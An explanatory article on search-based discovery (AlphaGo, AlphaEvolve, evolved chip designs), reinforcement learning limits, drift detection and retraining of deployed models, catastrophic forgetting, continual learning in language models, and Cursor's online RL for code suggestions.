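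AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised professionals and helped it win. DeepMind gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. Fan Hui, the European champion, explains on Google Arts & Culture that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a human player was to choose it. A program that used only this estimate to imitate people would have played the move about once in 10,000 such positions. AlphaGo could also look ahead and estimate who would win, and these predictions outweighed the move's low probability. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but after this move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

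In the fourth game, Lee played a move that had the same 1 in 10,000 chance, and it helped him win. The figure measures how unusual a move is among human players, not how good it is. Most moves that experts almost never play are bad, and a player or program has to look ahead to find the good ones.

Ten years after the match, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis argued in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that move 37 was the sign that these techniques were ready for scientific problems. Science has no opponent and no fixed end point, so the method carries over most easily to problems where a computer can score a proposed answer.

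### Programs in place of moves

Designing an algorithm is often a problem of this type, since a computer can run a proposed program and measure the result. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system in which a language model writes the proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the system keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution. The language model modifies some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the cycle repeats. The model's weights can stay frozen because the improvement accumulates in the population.

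The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either three who all know one another or thirteen who are all strangers to one another. To prove that it is at least 61, a search needs to find only one pattern of acquaintance among 60 guests that contains neither group. An evaluator can score each proposed pattern by counting the forbidden groups in it. Patterns with fewer are better, and a pattern with none proves the bound.

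Znews' *Google gây sốc* reports that in March 2026 AlphaEvolve raised the known lower bound for R(3,13) from 60 to 61. It also raised the bounds for R(3,18), R(4,13), R(4,14) and R(4,15) by one each, to 100, 139, 148 and 159. The old records had stood for 6 to 20 years. AlphaEvolve found the patterns indirectly, by evolving programs that search for them. Some of these programs started from random patterns and others from algebraic constructions.

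People still have to describe the problem, supply a simple starting program and usually write the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that this took considerable effort over many months. The experts often discovered an unwritten constraint only when early results violated it. Defining what would count as a solution was a large share of the work, even though nobody showed the system one.

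### The matrix multiplication record and its corrections

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it at two levels handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49.

Saving one multiplication matters because the entries of a matrix can themselves be blocks of numbers, so the same method can be used again inside each block. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has six levels of blocks, and using 48 multiplications instead of 49 at each level cuts the total number of multiplications by about 12 per cent. The practical gain may be smaller, because additions and moving data also take time.

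News reports, including the one by Znews, credited AlphaEvolve with breaking a 56-year record. But 48 was not a new number. The mathematics blog cp4space (2022) had already described a little-known method by Shmuel Winograd that also uses 48, and MaplePrimes' *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* points out that Abraham Waksman got down to 46 in 1970, provided that division by 2 is possible. Winograd's method rests on the identity

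a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

The right-hand side has more multiplications than the left, but a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so the method calculates each once and reuses it. Each of the 16 entries in the answer needs two new products, which makes 32. The row terms add 8 and the column terms another 8, for a total of 48.

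The identity holds only if the order of multiplication makes no difference. This is true of ordinary numbers but not of matrices, so Winograd's and Waksman's methods cannot work on blocks within blocks, while AlphaEvolve's can. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor found a block method with 47 multiplications in 2022, but it works only in a special arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The claim that AlphaEvolve improved on Strassen is therefore accurate for methods that work on blocks and with complex numbers.

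*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) improved on it a month later by removing the need for complex numbers. Nobody is known to have reached 47 multiplications outside the special arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* presents this as an open problem. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, calls some aspects of AlphaEvolve particularly impressive but lists clear inaccuracies and hype in published accounts of it.

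How much the evolutionary part contributes is also uncertain. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source successor, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested plainer methods. Asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best one matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two of nine problems. Basing new attempts on earlier ones raised that to four, even though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more built-in expert knowledge. The same plain method also matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, another open-source evolutionary system, on six. A team with a new problem should probably try repeated sampling first and spend the time it saves on the evaluator.

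Google DeepMind has since moved to teams of agents. In November, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush applied them to quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes (*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, 2026). The headline figure in Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times* (2026) is the best case. The agents also proved their algorithms correct in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Mathematicians used Lean on some of the machine-found proofs of 2026 as well.

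### Radio chips and an evolved circuit

Search can also design physical objects. Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, radar and satellite links, and engineers usually build them from hand-crafted layouts and templates. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues worked backwards from the required performance. Their group at Princeton trained a neural network to predict how a metal structure of almost any shape would handle signals. The network is much faster than a full physics simulation. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the structures and kept those predicted to perform best.

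A designer who divides a small area into a 16 × 16 grid and either fills each cell with metal or leaves it empty can make 2²⁵⁶ different structures, or about 10⁷⁷. Templates cover a tiny fraction of them.

One of the Princeton amplifiers, from 2023, works from 30 to 100 GHz. It set records for bandwidth, output power and efficiency, according to AInauten News's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* article by Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* quotes his description of an amplifier layout as "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". Sengupta told The Engineer, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

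The record claims come from the designers, and a record depends on which other amplifiers they compared. But an outside laboratory can measure a finished chip without understanding its layout. Measurement is necessary because a search that relies on a predictor will also find structures whose performance the predictor overestimates. The Princeton group built and tested several of its designs, and they worked. Other researchers are pursuing similar methods. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes one by a doctoral student at the University of Southern California.

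In a classic 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a small corner of a reprogrammable chip to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. He scored each candidate by running it on the real chip. After thousands of generations, the circuit separated the tones almost perfectly, using at most 100 logic cells and no clock, the regular pulse that synchronises most digital circuits. Some cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. They apparently affected their neighbours through physical properties of the chip that digital designers normally ignore.

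Those properties vary with temperature and from chip to chip. Thompson's circuit became unreliable outside the temperature range in which it had evolved, and it worked less well on another part of the same chip. The circuit relied on a shortcut, as the credit model did when it used the stamp. Scoring every candidate on several chips at several temperatures would have penalised that shortcut from the start.

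### Why the results look alien

Thompson's objective rewarded circuits for separating two tones, but not for being readable to an engineer. Suppose a search compares a neat, symmetrical amplifier that is 41.0 per cent efficient with an irregular one that is 41.3 per cent efficient. If efficiency is the whole objective, the search selects the irregular design. The designers could reverse that result by subtracting half a percentage point for irregularity, but they can make such adjustments only for qualities they know how to measure. Symmetry is much easier to measure than whether a colleague would understand the circuit.

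Irregular designs also far outnumber symmetrical ones. On the 16 × 16 grid, only one pattern in 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, has matching left and right halves. Unless symmetry improves performance, a search that treats all patterns alike will almost never end on a symmetrical one. Engineers rarely consider irregular designs, because they favour symmetry and separate modules, which make a design easier to calculate, explain and repair. Fan Hui similarly describes AlphaGo's decisions as free of the tradition and teaching that shape human play.

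A search without human habits can still arrive at good solutions people already know. AlphaZero independently discovered the twelve most common human chess openings and played each of them frequently during training. The form of a solution also affects how easily people can follow it. AlphaEvolve works on Python code, which a programmer can at least read line by line, unlike a metal pattern.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable

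Developers often use maths and programming problems to train language models with reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities, as AlphaZero's training did, or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do sometimes.

Yue and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. They compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts.

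To see how this can happen, suppose a base model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each of ten problems per attempt, while the trained model always solves seven of them and never solves the other three. With one attempt, the base model's expected score is 10 per cent and the trained model's is 70 per cent. With k attempts, the base model's expected score is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which passes 70 per cent at twelve attempts and 99 per cent at 44. The trained model stays at 70 per cent. Training made the model much more useful to somebody who asks once, but it can no longer solve three problems that the base model sometimes could.

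Pass@k alone could mislead, because a model with enough attempts will sometimes guess a right answer. But Yue and colleagues also examined the reasoning, and found that the base models could already produce the trained models' solutions. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on the trained model's reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one, did add new ways of reasoning. Imitation can therefore teach a model a great deal that it lacked, as long as a stronger model already has that ability.

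The likely cause is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model happens to try. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 16 attempts per round, only about 0.16 per cent of rounds include a success. The other rounds contain no success to reinforce. AlphaZero had the same difficulty with untried moves, and noise and search helped it overcome this.

One reply is that the training runs were too short. Researchers at Nvidia argued this in 2025 using ProRL, a method that continued reinforcement learning for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of tasks. They reported that the resulting model solved some problems that the base model failed on every attempt, however many it was allowed. This is direct evidence against a fixed limit, although any such test has to stop at some number of attempts.

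In another reply, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems, called a curriculum, can take a model beyond what its base model could do. To see why this could work, suppose a problem requires two steps and the model gets each right 1 per cent of the time, so it solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts. On easier problems that need only one of the steps, 16 attempts have about a 15 per cent chance of including at least one success, which is enough to learn from. Once the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, it solves the full problem 81 per cent of the time.

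Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts the base model gets. It is more useful to ask whether the model would succeed within a practical number of attempts than whether it could ever succeed. With 10,000 attempts, the base model in this example would have a 63 per cent chance of solving the problem, so a strict critic could say it already had the ability. But a tiny chance of success cannot be enough. AlphaZero began with random weights, and even a random player has some chance of playing any legal game. With 30 legal moves at each turn, its chance of reproducing a particular 60-move sequence is about 1 in 10⁸⁸, and nobody would say that such a player already had AlphaZero's ability.

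On that test, Yue and colleagues have good evidence that the training methods common in early 2025 mostly made existing abilities more reliable. ProRL and the curriculum argument are reasons to doubt that this is a permanent limit of reinforcement learning, and the models in the 2025 experiments are much weaker than those of late 2026. Developers can test this on their own tasks by measuring pass@1 and pass@100 before and after training. If only pass@1 has risen and the task has an automatic checker, sampling the base model a hundred times may work as well as training. Without a checker, nobody can tell which of the hundred answers is correct, so the trained model is the better choice.

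## Detecting change and updating the rule

Training and search both produce a rule that suits the conditions when the data was collected or the score was defined, and those conditions change. A bank that trained its credit model on loans from 2023 may still use it in 2026, after interest rates, applicants and its products have changed. The bank has to notice when the model no longer fits, then update it without breaking what still works.

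### Kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time in the data a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Suppose the bank opens a branch near a university and its applicants become younger. If young applicants are as likely to default as similar ones were before, only the inputs have drifted. Researchers call this covariate shift or virtual drift. The model's rule may still be right, but if the training data contained few young borrowers, the model learned little about them and may make more errors.

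The frequency of outcomes can also change, which researchers call label shift. Suppose that 60 per cent of borrowers who default had missed a payment in the previous year, compared with 10 per cent of those who repay. If 5 per cent of all borrowers default, an applicant with a missed payment has a 24 per cent chance of defaulting. A recession then doubles the overall default rate to 10 per cent, while missed payments remain as common within each group as before. The same applicant's chance of defaulting is now 40 per cent, but a model trained before the recession will still estimate it at 24 per cent.

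In real drift, or concept drift, the outcome that goes with a given input changes. If a large local employer announces that it will close, its staff may apply for loans with the same incomes and debts as last year, but far more of them will default. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) gives a medical example in which a new strain of an illness appears and the same symptoms no longer point to the same disease.

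The bank can detect input drift without knowing any outcomes by comparing this month's applications with the training data. This comparison does not reveal the effect of the closure, because the applications look the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) points out that a detector without correct labels can find a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes only if the inputs also change.

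Label shift is a partial exception. In the recession example, the share of all applicants with a missed payment rises from 12.5 to 15 per cent. A bank that knows that 60 per cent of defaulters and 10 per cent of repayers have a missed payment can calculate from this rise that the default rate is now 10 per cent, before any of the new loans default. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a method that estimates label shift from unlabelled data. Such estimates assume that defaulters' applications still look as they did before, and that repayers' do too. If the extra missed payments came from the new university branch, the bank's answer would be wrong.

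### A drift detector, step by step

Once outcomes arrive, a rising error rate is the most direct sign of a problem, but error rates also vary by chance. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) presents the Drift Detection Method (DDM), a simple way to decide when a rise is too large to dismiss as chance.

After each case, the detector calculates p, the share of wrong predictions so far, and its standard deviation

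s = √(p(1 − p)/i),

where i is the number of cases. It remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and declares drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the best point so far came after 1,000 cases, with an error rate of 10 per cent. The standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000) = 0.0095, which puts the warning line at 0.119 and the drift line at 0.1285. Conditions then change, and the model starts to get a quarter of cases wrong.

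| Cases | Errors | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1000 | 0.0095 | 0.1095 | Best so far |
| 1,040 | 110 | 0.1058 | 0.0095 | 0.1153 | No signal |
| 1,068 | 117 | 0.1096 | 0.0096 | 0.1191 | Warning |
| 1,148 | 137 | 0.1193 | 0.0096 | 0.1289 | Drift |

The detector compares the sum p + s with the lines, so it declares drift while p itself is still below 12 per cent. It then trains a new model on the cases from the warning onwards, which number only 81 in this example. According to *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, DDM starts building the new model at the warning while the old one continues to make predictions. If p + s falls back before it reaches the drift line, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

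Gama and colleagues tested the method on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market, predicting whether the price would rise or fall relative to its recent average. A decision tree trained on all the past data got 18.7 per cent of the last day's cases wrong. With DDM, which kept only the latest 3,836 records, the error was 10.4 per cent. An exhaustive search for the best starting date, which used the answers for the test day, found no lower error. The benefit of DDM depended on the model. On some artificial data, it cut a neural network's error from 35.1 to 0.2 per cent, but a simpler linear model often gained little or nothing.

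### False alarms, slow changes and late labels

DDM's lines depend on the best result so far, so a lucky start can cause a false alarm. A model with a true error rate of 10 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of making at most one error in its first 30 cases. If it makes exactly one, the drift line is 0.033 + 3 × 0.033 = 0.13. Eleven errors in the first hundred cases would be normal for this model, but they give p + s = 0.11 + 0.03 = 0.14 and set off the alarm. The detector also tests after every case, so even a small chance of a false alarm each time adds up over thousands of cases.

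In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) ran DDM at a software library's default settings on simulated data that never changed, and DDM raised a false alarm in 80 per cent of the runs. No setting he tried eliminated the false alarms. Gama and colleagues had reported none on a set of census data, so the rate clearly varies with the data and the model. A team that plans to retrain automatically at every alarm should first run its detector on data from a period it knows to be stable.

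DDM also reacts slowly after a long stable period, because it averages over all the cases since its last reset. If the error rate had stayed at 10 per cent for 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the same jump to 25 per cent would take about 415 further cases to reach the drift line, rather than 148. DDM can miss a smaller change altogether. If the error rate in the example settled at 12 per cent, p + s would cross the warning line but never reach the drift line.

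An adaptive window adjusts its own length, so nobody has to guess the right one beforehand. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent results and compares its older part with its newer part at many possible split points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN drops the older part. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. The method has mathematical limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes. In Oda's tests, it had far fewer false alarms than DDM but missed 60 per cent of the changes in one type of simulated data, where only a threshold in the rule had shifted.

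Changes also happen at different speeds. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish sudden drift from gradual drift, in which old and new patterns mix for a while, and incremental drift, which happens in many small steps. For gradual drift they prefer EDDM, a variant of DDM that tracks the number of cases between errors rather than the error rate. They warn that noise easily triggers it. In Oda's tests, EDDM raised false alarms in every run.

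All these detectors need correct outcomes, which can arrive late. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts whether a patient will die within six months. A hospital that applies it to 200 patients a day will have made more than 36,000 further predictions before it can check today's. Oda measured the effect of such delays on his own monitor, which detected a change in the relation after 1,300 cases when labels arrived immediately, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delays did not affect its detection of input drift, which needs no labels.

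Oda's monitor trains two classifiers to predict whether a case comes from an older or a newer period. The first uses only the inputs, and if it predicts well, the inputs have changed. The second also uses the outcome, and if that improves its predictions, the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. In 40 simulated runs, the monitor raised no false alarms and identified every change correctly, though it needed between 500 and 1,650 cases to do so. But Oda also designed the benchmark, and 40 runs without a false alarm are still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent.

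### Decay in hospital models

*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a hospital that shut down its sepsis model during the Covid-19 pandemic after the model's alerts more than doubled. Covid raises the risk of sepsis, so the extra alerts may have been correct. But hospitals can count alerts on the day they occur, so the alert rate gives an early signal of change when diagnoses come late.

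Their own study of six models at two German hospitals found no comparable surge. The models ranked patients by risk as well during the pandemic as before it, but the probabilities from the sepsis and delirium models became less accurate. Decay is not inevitable, even in a pandemic, so a team has to measure it for each model.

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, give the fullest numbers, which come from a simulation on past records rather than live use. They trained a model to predict on arrival whether a patient would need a bed, using 133,814 visits to an emergency department in Western Australia in 2016 and 2017. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from the next six years. They left one version unchanged and retrained the others every six or three months on all the data up to that point.

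| Average for 2018–2023 | Frozen | Retrained every six months | Retrained every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUROC** | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| **Daily error in predicted beds** | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |

AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who needed a bed a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. The frozen model's AUROC was slightly higher in use than the 0.860 it had reached on its training data, but its bed error had risen from almost nothing to more than seven beds a day. A manager who watched only AUROC would have missed this problem. The two measures can diverge because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model overestimates every patient's chance of admission by 4 percentage points, the order stays the same, but with 200 patients a day it predicts eight beds too many.

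Retraining reduced the bed error but did not stop it from growing. Williams and colleagues suggest that recent changes had too little weight, because each round of retraining also used all the older records. A shorter training window would give recent visits more weight but leave fewer examples to learn from.

### When to retrain

A fixed schedule is the easiest to run because the team can plan the labelling and testing in advance. It also corrects slow changes that a detector might miss. The hospital figures suggest that retraining need not be very frequent, since Williams and colleagues found no reliable difference between retraining every three months and every six. But a sudden change just after a retraining date can go uncorrected for months.

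With triggered retraining, the team retrains the model when a detector raises an alarm. This responds faster to sudden change and saves effort in quiet periods, but it depends on a reliable detector and prompt labels. The team also benefits from knowing what kind of drift set off the alarm. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a change in the relation raised accuracy from 60.4 to 86.2 per cent on one set of data and from 86.7 to 91.7 per cent on another. After a change in the inputs alone, retraining required 2,000 new labels and raised accuracy from 89.4 to 89.6 per cent. After a recession that changes only the frequency of default, the bank could recalculate its probabilities with the new base rate, as in the step from 24 to 40 per cent, without changing the rest of the model.

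Continuous updating changes the model after every case or small batch. Khan and Sadaoui consider it useful for gradual drift but resource-intensive. It suits a recommender or a fraud filter, where outcomes arrive quickly and patterns change constantly. But the team never has a fixed version to test, and a batch of wrong labels alters the live rule at once. User feedback adds similar risks, and in regulated fields the law may restrict such updates.

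For a credit or hospital model, it is sensible to schedule updates by default and use a detector that can bring the next one forward. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* also describes a silent trial, in which a model makes predictions on live cases but staff do not see them. A new version can run in such a trial alongside the old one before replacing it. The old version is worth keeping because some conditions return. In Oda's test on a benchmark of insect recordings, three of six periods followed nearly the same relation because the temperature had returned to an earlier level.

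### Why updating damages a network

A team can retrain a small decision tree from scratch on the old and new data together. Retraining a large network this way is slow and costly, so developers prefer to continue training the existing weights on the new data alone. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network loses earlier abilities during such an update.

Training a model on new data can make it wrong on old cases, even if it has only two weights. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old data the inputs are always x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 and the correct answer is 1, so training has arrived at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. In the new data both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 3. The model predicts 1, which is 2 too low. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it raises both equally, until w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model now predicts the new cases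 correctly, but it predicts 2 instead of 1 on the old ones. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have fitted both, but training did not reach them because the objective no longer included the old cases.

In a large network, each weight contributes to many features, so an update for one purpose disturbs many others. Making the network larger does not seem to solve this. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models forget more than smaller ones.

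Long training on changing data can also make a network worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network on thousands of image tasks in a row, each of which was to tell two classes of picture apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89 per cent on an early task to about 77 per cent on the 2,000th, roughly what a linear model achieves. One cause is that a ReLU neuron whose total is negative for every input always outputs 0. Its slope is then also 0, so gradient descent can no longer change it. Dohare and colleagues kept their networks able to learn by regularly giving a few little-used neurons new random weights.

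### Remedies for forgetting

Replay mixes some old data into the new training data. If the two-weight model trains on old and new cases together, only w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 give zero error, so it learns both sets of cases. A sample of the old data is often enough, but it has to be well chosen and stored. The Bosch factory would have to choose very carefully because it had more sensor data than it could keep.

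Another approach needs no old data during the update. It penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. In elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, training minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here L_new is the error on the new data, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and θᵢ* is its value after the old task. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's old predictions depend on that weight, and people choose λ to set how much the old task counts. In the example, w₂ had no effect on the old cases because its input was 0, so F₂ = 0, while F₁ = 1. With λ = 10, the solution w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, which changes the old predictions, now has a penalty of 5 × 1 × (2 − 1)² = 5. Changing w₂ adds no penalty, so training settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, where both the error and the penalty are 0.

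The formula treats each weight separately, although in real networks weights often matter in combination. As updates accumulate, the penalty also holds more weights in place, which leaves the network less able to learn new things.

A separate memory avoids the conflict by leaving the old weights unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small add-on next to each frozen block of weights. A 4,096 × 4,096 block has almost 17 million weights, while a typical add-on, made of two 4,096 × 8 strips, has about 65,000. Transformer compares these add-ons to sticky notes in a cookbook, which are fine for small changes but could not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Google's Titans design places a small memory module beside a frozen main model, and the module updates its own weights during use whenever something surprising happens.

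In on-policy training, the model writes its own answers and training adjusts their probabilities. A model trained to copy another model's answers has to learn to produce some that it would almost never have given, which can require large changes to its weights. On-policy training therefore tends to keep the new behaviour closer to the old and do less damage to unrelated abilities. The Berkeley comparison of update methods is consistent with this.

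### Continual learning in language models

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combined stored notes with on-policy training. Small models played two simple grid games without being told the rules. After each batch of games, the model wrote down general lessons, such as which moves were illegal. A frozen copy of the model, given these lessons in its prompt, served as the teacher. The model itself answered without the lessons, and training moved its probabilities, word by word, towards the teacher's. The improved model then played again and wrote better lessons, and the cycle repeated.

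On Frozen Lake, where the player must cross a 3 × 3 grid without falling into a hole, a model with 1.7 billion weights initially solved 7.3 per cent of unseen maps. It solved 23.8 per cent with the lessons in its prompt, and 31.1 per cent after training moved them into its weights. On the box-pushing game Sokoban, a larger model improved from 7.5 to 21.4 per cent, but reached only 7.8 per cent when trained on raw records of games instead of the lessons. Lessons from a bigger model helped less than the model's own, perhaps because they described strategies it could not carry out.

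Dong and colleagues checked for forgetting with an unrelated instruction-following test. On-policy training left the score close to its original level, while training on the teacher's own answers clearly lowered it. This supports the on-policy explanation. However, the model still fails more than two thirds of the maps on a 3 × 3 grid, so it is far from ready for practical work.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) tested updates to a model against an opponent that also learned, changing its approach as the model improved. The model, which had 8 billion weights, had to follow a set of complex rules while the opponent, another model, tried to persuade it to break them. It went through 100 scenarios in five batches. A replay store kept its recent conversations, and training used them to update a LoRA add-on while the model stayed in service.

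| | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| **No adaptation** | 27.2 | – |
| **Examples in the prompt** | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| **Weight updates, plain reinforcement learning (REINFORCE++)** | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| **Weight updates, self-distillation** | 75.2 | 4.2 |

Forgetting here is the average drop from the model's best score on an earlier batch to its final score on that batch. Putting examples in the prompt left the model slightly worse than doing nothing. Changing the weights helped in both cases, but the plain version caused almost as much forgetting as the prompt method. Self-distillation, which trains the model to answer as it would have if given written feedback, worked best. This is much like the teacher in the grid games.

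With the plain method, keeping each conversation in the replay store for up to 25 updates improved results. At 50 updates, training became unstable because the old conversations no longer resembled what the model would write. Fallah and colleagues describe the system as a prototype, and they tested it on a single task with an automatic checker.

In *Memory Bank Compression for Continual Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Katraouras and Rafailidis (2026) worked on new facts rather than new skills. Their system turns each new document into a compact set of numbers and stores it outside the model, so it can learn the document without further training. Because this store grows with every document, they built a fixed catalogue of typical entries and stored only the catalogue number of the closest match. On question sets built from news articles and Wikipedia, this took 0.3 per cent of the memory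 that the strongest competing method needed, and they report better answers as well. The catalogue comes from earlier training, so documents unlike anything in that training may fit it poorly.

These results are progress on forgetting, but they come from small models and short sequences of similar tasks. An assistant in daily use would have to learn thousands of unrelated lessons over a year, many of them without clear feedback.

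### How much of a bottleneck is it?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. According to Transformer, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed with him. They argue that much of a worker's value comes from experience built up on the job, which a model that starts each day from the same weights cannot gain, however capable it is. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a related argument in March 2026. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarises their paper as arguing that people still collect the data, design the training and rebuild the model whenever it fails in new conditions. The researchers propose a control system that would itself decide what to learn from and when.

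Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was an easier problem than it looked. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others doubt that it needs solving. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that ever larger systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that models could transform society even if they never learned continually.

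Douglas's prediction is hard to judge because he did not define "satisfying". If he meant that widely used models would learn from experience by updating their weights, while keeping their earlier abilities, the prediction had not come true by November 2026. Most deployed language models still had fixed weights, and Google's October method was still in research. On a looser reading, an assistant that improves through stored notes, long prompts and frequent new versions would count. Such products exist, and stored notes helped the bank agent.

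The two sides also disagree about what such workarounds can achieve. AlphaEvolve's results with a frozen language model favour Lambert's view, but a computer can score each of AlphaEvolve's programs, while much of what an employee learns in six months can't be scored that way. Dong and colleagues' experiment favours Patel's side, since the same lessons helped more in the weights than in the prompt. A company can test this on its own work by giving a system a month of real tasks, then measuring whether it handles new ones better than on the first day and still passes the tests it passed before.

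## Learning from users while in use

The maker of a code editor can see within seconds whether a programmer wanted a suggestion, while a bank can wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults. Feedback this fast lets a company update a model several times a day from what its users do. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has described such a system in unusual detail. According to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026, and the tool was renamed Grok Build on 30 November. The accounts of how the system learns date from before the sale, and all the performance figures in them are Cursor's own.

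### Learning when to stay silent

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit. Its model runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). If the model is confident enough, the editor displays the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so it is best to show nothing when the code doesn't contain enough information for any model to predict what comes next.

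One way to reduce unwanted suggestions is to add a separate filter. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, scored each suggestion with a logistic regression that had 11 inputs, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing unwanted suggestions, so it trained the model with reinforcement learning on users' reactions.

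Jain explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 40 per cent chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10 per cent chance has an average reward of −0.15. Showing no suggestion gives a reward of 0, so a model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. A company that preferred a threshold of 50 per cent could use rewards of 0.5 and −0.5. Cursor's real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

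### The policy gradient

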